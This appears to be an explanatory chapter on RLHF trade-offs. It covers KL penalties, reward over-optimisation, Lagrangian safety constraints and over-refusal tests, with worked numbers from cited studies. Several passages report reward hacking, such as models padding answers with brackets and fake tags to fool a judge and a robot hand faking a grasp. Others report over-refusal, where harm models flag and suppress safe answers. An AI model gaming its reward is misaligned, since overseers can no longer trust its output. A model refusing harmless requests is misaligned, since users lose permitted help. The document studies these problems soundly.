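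Most of this evidence comes from open models with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and none of these studies measured the loss in the leading commercial models of 2026. The studied model closest to those in size is the open model DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, which Sun, Liu and colleagues trained with their method. The share of harmful requests that it answered safely rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share in which its reasoning was also safe rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The team reports no scores for this model in mathematics or programming, the abilities that declined most in the smaller models.

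## What does it cost to keep a model close to its starting point?

In RLHF, limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point lowers the learned reward that training can reach. The limit often still improves the model's answers, because the learned reward is reliable only for answers that resemble those it was trained on.

### Why developers limit drift

KL divergence, the measure of drift introduced earlier, is calculated from answers written by the trained model. For each answer, we take the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats. If the trained model is typically ten times as likely as the starting model to give these answers, the divergence is about 2.3 nats.

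Best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training, gives another sense of the scale. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the usual KL penalty when training OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They say the penalty keeps the model's writing varied and discourages summaries very different from those the reward model has seen. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) adds that the penalty preserves the starting model's knowledge, the kind of ability whose loss was measured in the previous section.

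Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. They trained models with a range of penalty weights and asked people to compare the models' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. At first, people liked the models' summaries more as the learned reward rose. With further training, people liked them less, and eventually a higher learned reward meant a worse summary, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

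### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring a whole curve this way would take more human judgments than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its score is the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Each smaller model's score is a proxy reward.

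They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model. They set the starting model's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

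reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α represents the early gains, and β represents how strongly the proxy's errors pull the gold reward back down as the model drifts.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

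Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked at a higher value and at a larger KL divergence. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaked.

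Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain, so a limit on KL divergence that suits one method may not suit another. Some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward.

### When a constraint has a negative cost

Suppose reinforcement learning follows the second formula with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and the proxy reward is 0.5d. These values are invented, but Gao and colleagues did see the proxy reward keep growing roughly in line with d. Without a limit, training ends at 100 nats. The table shows what different limits do. A negative cost means that the limit raises the reward.

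| Limit on KL divergence | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Cost in proxy reward | Cost in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training ends at 100 nats) | 5.0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| 64 nats | 4.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| 36 nats | 3.0 | 0.85 | 2.0 | −0.46 |
| 20 nats | 2.2 | 0.90 | 2.8 | −0.50 |
| 9 nats | 1.5 | 0.84 | 3.5 | −0.45 |
| 4 nats | 1.0 | 0.72 | 4.0 | −0.33 |

Tightening the limit always lowers the proxy reward, but the gold reward rises until the limit is down to about 20 nats and then falls. A researcher who looked only at the proxy would report that a 20-nat limit lowers the reward by 2.8 points, even though it makes the model half a standard deviation better.

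As defined earlier, a cost can't be negative, and that still holds for the proxy reward, which training maximises. A looser limit also makes models with a higher gold reward available, but training doesn't produce them. The unconstrained model ends up so far below the best available gold reward that a constrained model has a higher gold reward than it does.

Whether keeping a model close to its starting point hurts or helps therefore depends on how good the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a score from a small language model judge that could see the correct answer but was easy to fool. The table gives accuracy on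 the test problems.

| Reward used in training | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points with the rule, but raised the larger model's accuracy by 54 points with the judge. Models trained without a penalty had learned to fill their answers with brackets and invented formatting tags, which the judge scored highly.

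The last column shows that gradient regularisation, another form of protection, gave higher accuracy than the KL penalty in all four cases. It steers training away from places where the reward changes sharply, on the theory that a proxy's errors often look like narrow spikes. Part of the accuracy lost under the KL penalty was therefore method gap.

Developers who can check answers automatically have less reason to limit drift. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training reasoning models, rewards correct final answers and drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. That seems right, although developers who can't repair the proxy still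 need KL control.

### Is a KL penalty any better than stopping early?

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty and let the model drift. When they added penalties of different strengths, the model stopped drifting sooner, but the curve of gold reward against KL divergence stayed the same. Ending an unpenalised run at the same KL divergence would therefore have given the same gold reward. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward with no measurable gain in gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

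Later results suggest that the KL penalty helps even with early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping in another set of experiments, in which models learned to follow instructions. A model with 3 billion parameters produced the preferred answer 44.2% of the time without the penalty and 52.8% with it, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

They also raised the gold-reward curve itself by periodically replacing the reference model with the current model, instead of always measuring drift from the original. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time according to a gold reward model, compared with 62.2% under an ordinary KL penalty. No fixed penalty weight did as well. The fall in gold reward therefore depends on the training method as well as on the proxy.

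A KL limit can also fail completely to stop a model from exploiting errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the starting model gives a particular nonsense answer once in a million answers, and the proxy mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training makes the model give it once in a thousand answers, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 and the KL divergence by less than 0.01 nats, although the other 999 answers are no better than before.

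*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows, then under any KL limit some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward over the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true reward without bound, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

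Their tests of two open reward models mostly pointed to light tails. They searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Producing the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. This is reassuring about extreme errors, but the other condition is doubtful. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model favoured longer summaries, so its errors were related to length.

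### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to make the answers people preferred more likely relative to the answers they rejected, measuring both probabilities against the starting model. Over-optimisation can still occur, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven settings for how far the model could drift from its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As the model drifted further, its win rate rose and then fell. With loose limits on drift, performance peaked after a quarter of the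 training data and then declined.

The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d was about as accurate, so there is better evidence that win rates rise and then fall as d increases than there is for the exact shape of the curve.

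Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example of three possible answers. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. DPO's training loss depends only on how likely the model is to write A relative to B, so a model that writes each half the time has the lowest possible loss, but a model that almost always writes C can have the same loss. Real datasets cover a tiny share of all possible answers, so a model can fit the comparisons in many ways while moving towards answers that no one has judged. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability to such answers.

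Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately a model predicted people's preferences and how good its summaries were. A developer would therefore have to judge new answers to find the peak, rather than rely on accuracy on the comparisons.

### How much drift can the data support?

A reward model trained on more comparisons should remain reliable further from the starting point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, turn this into a limit on how much reward any method can gain. With a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, they prove that the average gain in gold reward is at most

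σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The result comes from a simplified model in which every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A large σ means good and bad responses differ a lot, so choosing well matters more. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If p is small, a comparison made for one prompt rarely helps with another.

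The proof has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The starting model in this setting knows nothing about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality about KL divergence then says that, for any positive number t, a model within the budget gains at most

K/t + tσ²/2.

This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average, at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response. So even a perfect chooser can gain no more than the expected maximum of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

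When data are not the limiting factor, the slope of the bound with respect to K is σ/√(2K). For a method that reaches the bound, this slope is the gain per unit from slightly raising the KL limit. The table shows how the slope falls as K grows, and how many comparisons the bound requires before data stop being the limiting factor, assuming p = 0.001.

| KL budget K | Largest possible gain | Price per nat | Comparisons needed |
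|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 2σ | σ/2 | 3,200 |
| 8 nats | 4σ | σ/4 | 1.5 million |
| 18 nats | 6σ | σ/6 | 33 billion |
| 50 nats | 10σ | σ/10 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |

Tightening the limit by one nat lowers the bound five times as much at 2 nats as at 50. But no developer will ever have enough comparisons to use 50 nats in this setting. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, log(1 + 2pM) is log 601, or about 6.4. Beyond 6.4 nats the bound stays at about 3.6σ, so tightening the limit there doesn't lower it. Doubling the number of comparisons would raise the bound only to about 3.8σ.

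The figure of 6.4 nats depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues treat as a stylised quantity and do not estimate. The useful budget would be about 8.7 nats if p were 0.01 and about 4.1 if p were 0.0001. These budgets also assume that a model uses its KL divergence efficiently, which reinforcement learning doesn't do, so 6.4 nats shouldn't be taken as the right limit for a training run.

Aouad and colleagues show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound when both K and the amount of data are large. But at p = 0.001, their guarantee applies only with at least 8 million comparisons. With 300,000, the achievable gain could be well below 3.6σ.

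The bound levels off and never falls, unlike the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. In the simplified model, an ideal proxy would score each response at its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Its errors would average out even after optimisation, so pursuing a higher proxy reward could do no harm. A KL limit can raise the gold reward in practice because real proxies score some unfamiliar answers too highly.

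To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them up, and used the gold model to label the better response in each pair, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. On 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to pick the best of n responses, for n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached at any n.

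That peak grew in line with √(log M). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) for all three proxy sizes, and also when the responses were reweighted to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It explained about 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels.

The experiment is strong evidence that returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation without the square root and 99.2% with it. The statistical tests favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues selected among existing responses and did not train a language model, so they have not shown that their law holds for RLHF itself.

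### What a simulated judge leaves out

Nearly all studies of over-optimisation replace human evaluators with a "gold" reward model, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to guide training, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says this is meant to imitate human preferences, which are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

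People are also less consistent judges than a model. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for RLHF research, a person's choice differed from the majority of three people 35% of the time, while a single GPT-4 judge differed from its own majority only 10% of the time. Models trained and tested on human preferences over-optimised, meaning that further training eventually made them worse. This decline disappeared with the GPT-4 judge, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The decline returned when the simulation used 13 different judges and added random errors to their choices.

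A simulation can reproduce the shape of the human curve and still produce a model that people don't prefer. The version of *AlpacaFarm* with realistic noise ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did. But people chose the answers of a model trained on its simulated preferences over those of a reference model only 43% of the time, compared with 44% before that training and 55% for a model trained on human preferences.

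Gold and proxy reward models may also make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues built both from the GPT-3 family and warn that reward models are substantially correlated. If both overrate long answers, the gold reward will keep rising after the answers have become too long, so it will peak later than their actual quality does.

Even a gold model that predicted every human choice perfectly would reproduce the errors in those choices. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a gold model trained on their judgments would have given the hand a high score. A KL limit that seems too tight when measured with such a model may still be too loose for the people who will use the system.

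## How much reward or helpfulness do safety limits cost?

A limit on drift can improve a model's answers, but a limit on harm usually reduces reward or helpfulness. A robot's fastest route may run through a hazard, and the most complete answer to a question may include a dangerous detail. In simulated robots, the measured loss ranges from nothing to almost all the reward, and much of it comes from weak training methods. In chat models, many of the reported losses come from harm measures that flag safe answers as harmful.

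### Raising and lowering the multiplier

Researchers describe the robot's task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the robot observes its situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a charge. If R is the average total reward per episode and C is the average episode cost, the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy and d is the limit. The limit applies to whole episodes because an action can cause harm much later. A robot that enters a narrow passage at speed may be unable to avoid a collision ten steps afterwards.

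The Lagrangian approach, introduced earlier, solves the problem in a loop:

1. Set the multiplier λ to 0.
2. Train the policy for a while on reward minus λ times the charge.
3. Run the policy and measure its average episode cost C.
4. Change λ to λ + η(C − d), where η is a fixed step size, or to 0 if the result is negative.
5. Repeat from step 2 until λ settles.

Suppose the best policy with an average episode cost of x earns a reward of 2x − x²/100. With no limit, the robot does best at x = 100, where it earns 100. With a multiplier of λ, the best x is 100 − 50λ. Let the limit be 25 and η be 0.01. In the first round the episode cost is 100, which is 75 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.75. The episode cost then falls to 62.5 and λ rises to 1.125. The excess keeps halving each round as λ approaches 1.5 and the episode cost approaches 25.

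The robot now earns 43.75, which is 56.25 less than it earned without the limit. As in the cosine problem, the multiplier λ shows how much reward is lost per unit when the limit is tightened slightly. λ settled at 1.5, so tightening the limit from 25 to 24 lowers the reward by about 1.5.

If η is 0.04 instead, λ ends up alternating between 1 and 2, and the episode cost alternates between 50 and 0. The cost averages exactly 25, but every second policy breaks the limit, and the average reward is 37.5 instead of 43.75. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes such swings in real training and proposes a remedy borrowed from industrial control. The multiplier responds to the size of the current excess, how fast it is growing, and the excess accumulated so far.

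### What robots give up

In 2019, OpenAI researchers Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that on two of these tasks, PPO, which ignores safety costs, earned high rewards but had high episode costs. PPOLag, which adjusts a multiplier on those costs, always settled at the cost limit and still earned fairly high rewards. The successor benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports each agent's reward relative to PPO's and its episode cost relative to the limit, which makes lost reward easier to compare across tasks.

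The 2026 benchmark CRAX covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The table compares PPO with whichever agent earned the most reward with an average episode cost below 25. Episode costs are in brackets.

| Task | Level 1: PPO | Level 1: best under the limit | Loss | Level 3: PPO | Level 3: best under the limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal | 64.5 (228) | 64.3 (24) | Under 1% | 49.5 (461) | 40.8 (24) | 18% |
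| Walk with some feet raised | 16.8 (60) | 16.6 (12) | 1% | 15.6 (136) | 0.1 (1) | 99% |
| Reach goals past hazards | 36.6 (100) | 34.3 (25) | 6% | 25.7 (193) | 56.0 (24) | Gain of 118% |
| Circle inside a boundary | 127.0 (45) | 114.5 (25) | 10% | 127.5 (99) | 57.7 (24) | 55% |
| Reach a target with an arm | 205.9 (85) | 176.6 (6) | 14% | 206.2 (106) | 125.4 (24) | 39% |
| Run under a speed limit | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12) | 55% | 2,583 (607) | 903 (4) | 65% |
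| Walk under a low ceiling | 5,230 (20) | 5,230 (20) | None | 3,868 (54) | 2,753 (5) | 29% |
| Walk between hazard zones | 8,262 (15) | 9,137 (16) | Gain of 11% | 11,025 (37) | 4,303 (9) | 61% |

In the last two tasks at level 1, PPO already met the limit, so the limit did not reduce reward. The loss in reward was small where robots could steer around hazards. In one recorded episode, PPO went through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31.

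The loss is large where the reward and the charge depend on the same behaviour. The runner earns reward for moving forward but is charged for moving fast. At level 3, the robot with raised feet must keep four of its six legs off the ground, so it can barely walk.

The smallest differences may be noise. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent ten times, but the 95% confidence intervals still extended about 30% in each direction for the pushing and raised-feet tasks. The table also compares the best of several constrained agents with a single unconstrained one, which understates how much the limit reduces reward.

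PPO's reward is a poor estimate of what the best unconstrained agent could get on the goal-reaching task. At level 3, a constrained agent got more than twice as much reward as PPO, although PPO could have learned the same policy. The harder levels add solid obstacles, so an agent that learns to avoid them may also get stuck less often.

Other losses in the table are too large because the constrained agents stayed further below the cost limit than they needed to. On the hardest speed task, the best agent under the limit got a reward of 903 with an episode cost of 4, only a sixth of the limit. Another agent, trained with CRPO, got a reward of 2,846, but its episode cost of 36 was above the limit. A robot that used the CRPO policy in 64% of episodes and the first agent's policy in the rest would meet the limit, with an average episode cost of 24.7 and a reward of about 2,146. Its loss relative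 to CRPO, the best agent known on this task, would be 25%, instead of the 65% in the table. For walking between hazard zones, the same calculation, with PPO used in 57% of episodes, reduces the loss from 61% to 26%.

Tomilin and colleagues also found that agents trained directly on the hazard-zone task left much of their allowance unused. Agents that started from a policy already trained with PPO and then learned to obey the limit made better use of the allowance.

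Ordinary training settings had an even larger effect. One of them, the clip, limits how far a single update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward on the level 1 pushing task from 25 to 81, while its episode cost stayed just under 25. That reward is higher than PPO's at a clip of 0.3, so PPOLag's apparent loss of more than half the reward at 0.3 was method gap.

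Reward falls faster as the safety limit tightens. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. On some tasks, even a weak penalty lowers the reward substantially. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on agents that adapt to new tasks without retraining. On CarGoal, in which a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, a multiplier of 0.3 cut the reward by more than a quarter.

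### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Bai and colleagues, whose 2022 experiments measured the alignment tax, also described a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in RLHF. A chatbot trained harder to be harmless can refuse more, and it can produce more unsafe answers if trained harder to be helpful. Like any fixed penalty, a single reward that mixes the two aims doesn't limit how much harm the model may do.

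Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the robot method to this problem. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harm comparisons train a harm model, which the paper calls a "cost model". The developer maximises the average reward, minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A multiplier adjusts during training, as it does for the robots.

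After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, fell from 53% to 2.5% on the developers' test questions. People also judged the final model more helpful than the original. The safety limit may still have made it less helpful than a model trained for helpfulness alone.

### A price list for harmlessness

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, move along the trade-off curve without retraining the language model. Their method, LARA, scores each possible answer as r − λc, where r is its reward and c its harm score. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by

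exp((r − λc)/β),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give two answers. Answer A has a reward of 3 and a harm score of 2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a harm score of 0. With λ = 0, the new policy gives A 73% of the time, and the average harm is 1.46. With λ = 0.5, the two answers have the same reward after the harm penalty, so the policy gives each half the time and the average harm is 1. With λ = 1, it gives A 27% of the time, and the average harm is 0.54.

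Average harm never rises as λ increases, so repeatedly halving the search range finds the right multiplier for any achievable limit. Chittepu and colleagues did this using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. They then used best-of-20 sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, picking the answer with the highest r − λc.

| Limit on average harm | Multiplier | Average harm reached |
|---|---|---|
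| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None works | Not achievable |

Limits of −2 and −3 don't reduce reward because choosing the most helpful answer already meets them. As the limit tightens further, the reward lost per unit of harm reduction rises from almost nothing to 17 units, just before the limit becomes impossible to meet with this model.

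Adding up the marginal losses in reward as the limit tightens gives the total loss. Tightening the limit from −3.5 to −4 lowers reward by roughly 0.15 units, after allowing for the KL penalty, and tightening it further to −4.25 lowers it by roughly another 0.28. A developer who reported only the loss at −4 would therefore give little warning of how much further reward would fall under a slightly stricter limit.

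Uncertainty about the multiplier reduces reward further. Chittepu and colleagues chose a value at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, so harm ended up about 0.13 below most of the limits. The reward lost to this safety margin is about the margin multiplied by the reward lost per unit of tightening the limit. That comes to 0.08 units at a limit of −4 and 0.21 at −4.25, so the same margin loses more reward as the limit approaches the strictest achievable one.

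The size of the measured trade-off also depended on the judge. When separate reward and harm models scored the answers, raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and barely improved safety. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge, scores for both qualities were almost the same at λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. Across all the methods tested, its helpfulness and safety scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and safety into a single judgment of quality. That is plausible, but the separate models come from the research group that built the training data, so they may make some of the same errors as the models that LARA used to choose the answers.

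According to both kinds of judge, training with Safe RLHF gave a better trade-off than every method that left the model unchanged, so some of LARA's loss comes from the method rather than the safety limit. Best-of-20 sampling also generates 20 answers for each one the user sees. A developer who expects to change the limit often may still prefer LARA, since calculating a new multiplier takes minutes and requires no retraining.

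### Setting the limit as a share of the possible gain

A harm limit of −4 is meaningful only for the model that produces the scores. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two starting models had very different average scores. Learned rewards have no natural zero, since adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how those answers compare.

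Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, avoid an arbitrary number by setting the limit as a share of the gain that is available. They also reverse the usual roles, maximising safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. They used about 74,000 prompts, each with two existing answers, and set the minimum at

starting helpfulness + 0.7 × (highest possible helpfulness − starting helpfulness).

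The starting policy's average helpfulness score was −0.887, and always choosing the more helpful answer would have raised it to about −0.545. These scores put the minimum at −0.647. The learned policy almost reached it, at −0.648, and improved the safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. On about 7,000 test prompts, it met the minimum with a similar safety score.

Both scores improved because the starting policy was not the best choice for either goal. The cost of the helpfulness requirement is unknown because Latham and Moharrami do not report the safety score of a policy trained without it. The required minimum is 70% of the highest helpfulness possible with the two answers available for each prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, both the highest possible helpfulness and the minimum would be greater.

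### When the harm model flags safe answers

If a harm model scores safe answers as harmful, training suppresses those answers, and the constraint appears to reduce reward or helpfulness more than it does. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the harm model from Safe RLHF on 1,000 labelled answers. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own harm model, trained on the same data, missed 8 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 22 safe ones.

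Pandit and colleagues attribute the false alarms to training on comparisons. If people judge one safe answer slightly more harmful than another, training raises its harm score, and enough comparisons can push the score above the threshold for "unsafe". Comparisons also outnumber safety labels, since five answers to a prompt have five labels but form ten pairs. In the paper's worked example, all ten comparisons raise the score of the same safe answer, but at most four of the ten pairs can include it. A badly placed threshold could also explain many of the false alarms.

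They replaced the comparisons with plain labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

reward − λ × max(0, C − d).

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under this penalty exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. With R = 10 and λ = 30, for example, the excess is at most a third of a unit.

Setting λ to 30 brought every answer within the limit but also suppressed borderline answers that were safe and potentially useful. In theory, a large λ should not do this, because a model that stays within the limit incurs no penalty. With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training were still unsafe.

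Noise in the harm scores is a likely reason for the suppression. The harm model gives scores between 0 and 1, with a limit of 0.5. If it wrongly gives a safe answer 0.55, a penalty weight of 30 subtracts 1.5 from the reward, while a weight of 5 subtracts 0.25. The model being trained then learns to avoid any answer that might be misjudged. The reward lost by avoiding safe answers is method gap, because the limit itself permits them.

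Pandit and colleagues also changed the harm model and the training objective separately and had people judge the results.

| Harm model | Training objective | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From comparisons | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| From comparisons | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| From labels | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| From labels | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

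Changing both raised the share of safe answers by 30 points and the share of answers that were both safe and helpful by 31 points, so the original Safe RLHF model was well below the frontier on these prompts. However, the prompts came from the team's own collection, which also supplied the new harm model's training data, and this probably favoured the new method.

In a smaller test, the team generated ten answers to each of 80 prompts and used the reward and harm scores to select the best one. An expert judged 76 of the selected Safe RLHF answers helpful but only 49 safe. The expert judged 73 of the new method's answers helpful and 76 safe. Safety rose by 34 percentage points, while helpfulness fell by about 4. With only 80 prompts, the fall in helpfulness could be due to chance.

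### Testing for unnecessary refusals

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that contains only harmful requests. Over-refusal tests therefore include harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. OR-Bench, also from 2024, has 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't, and 600 toxic ones to detect models that answer everything.

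Pandit and colleagues had people judge their two chat models on XSTest. The Safe RLHF model handled 221 of the 250 harmless prompts and 179 of the 200 harmful ones correctly. The model trained with the new method handled 225 harmless and 191 harmful prompts correctly. The new model was therefore safer without refusing more harmless requests, although a difference of four prompts is too small to show that it refused fewer.

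The two halves of the test need separate scores, because a model could lose most of its safety and still do well on a combined score. Pandit and colleagues also combine the two, weighting harmless prompts 0.7 and harmful ones 0.3. On that scale, a model that answers everything scores 0.7 and one that refuses everything scores 0.3.

### Does preventing rare severe harm cost more?

All the limits so far apply to average harm. A limit on the worst cases can reduce reward much more. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route for a reward of 100 or a slow route for a reward of 80. The fast route causes no harm on 95% of trips and 200 units of harm on the other 5%, for an average of 10. The slow route causes 12 units on every trip. If average harm is limited to 25, the robot can take the fast route and lose no reward. If the limit of 25 applies instead to the average of the worst 5% of trips,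 a measure known as conditional value at risk, the robot must take the slow route and lose 20.

When both limits are set to the same number, a limit on the worst cases reduces the achievable reward at least as much as a limit on the average. The average harm in the worst 5% of trips can't be lower than the average over all trips, so any policy that meets the worst-case limit also meets the average limit. If the numbers differ, either limit can reduce reward more. For example, if the limit on average harm were 9 instead of 25, it would rule out both routes.

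A limit on the worst cases also rules out many of the random mixtures of policies that reduce the reward lost under an average limit. The mixed policy for the running robot meets the average limit of 25, but in 64% of episodes it uses a policy with an average episode cost of 36. A rule that at most 5% of episodes may exceed 25 would probably forbid this mixture.

If measured harm can't be negative, limiting its average to zero is equivalent to forbidding harm altogether, because the average can be zero only if the probability of harm is zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests existing methods with their limit on average harm set to 0.

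*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind LARA, replaces the limit on a language model's average harm with a comparison of whole distributions. It ranks the answers of the new model and of the starting model from least to most harmful, then compares the two lists position by position. The total improvement must reach a set level, and a developer can give more weight to the most harmful answers.

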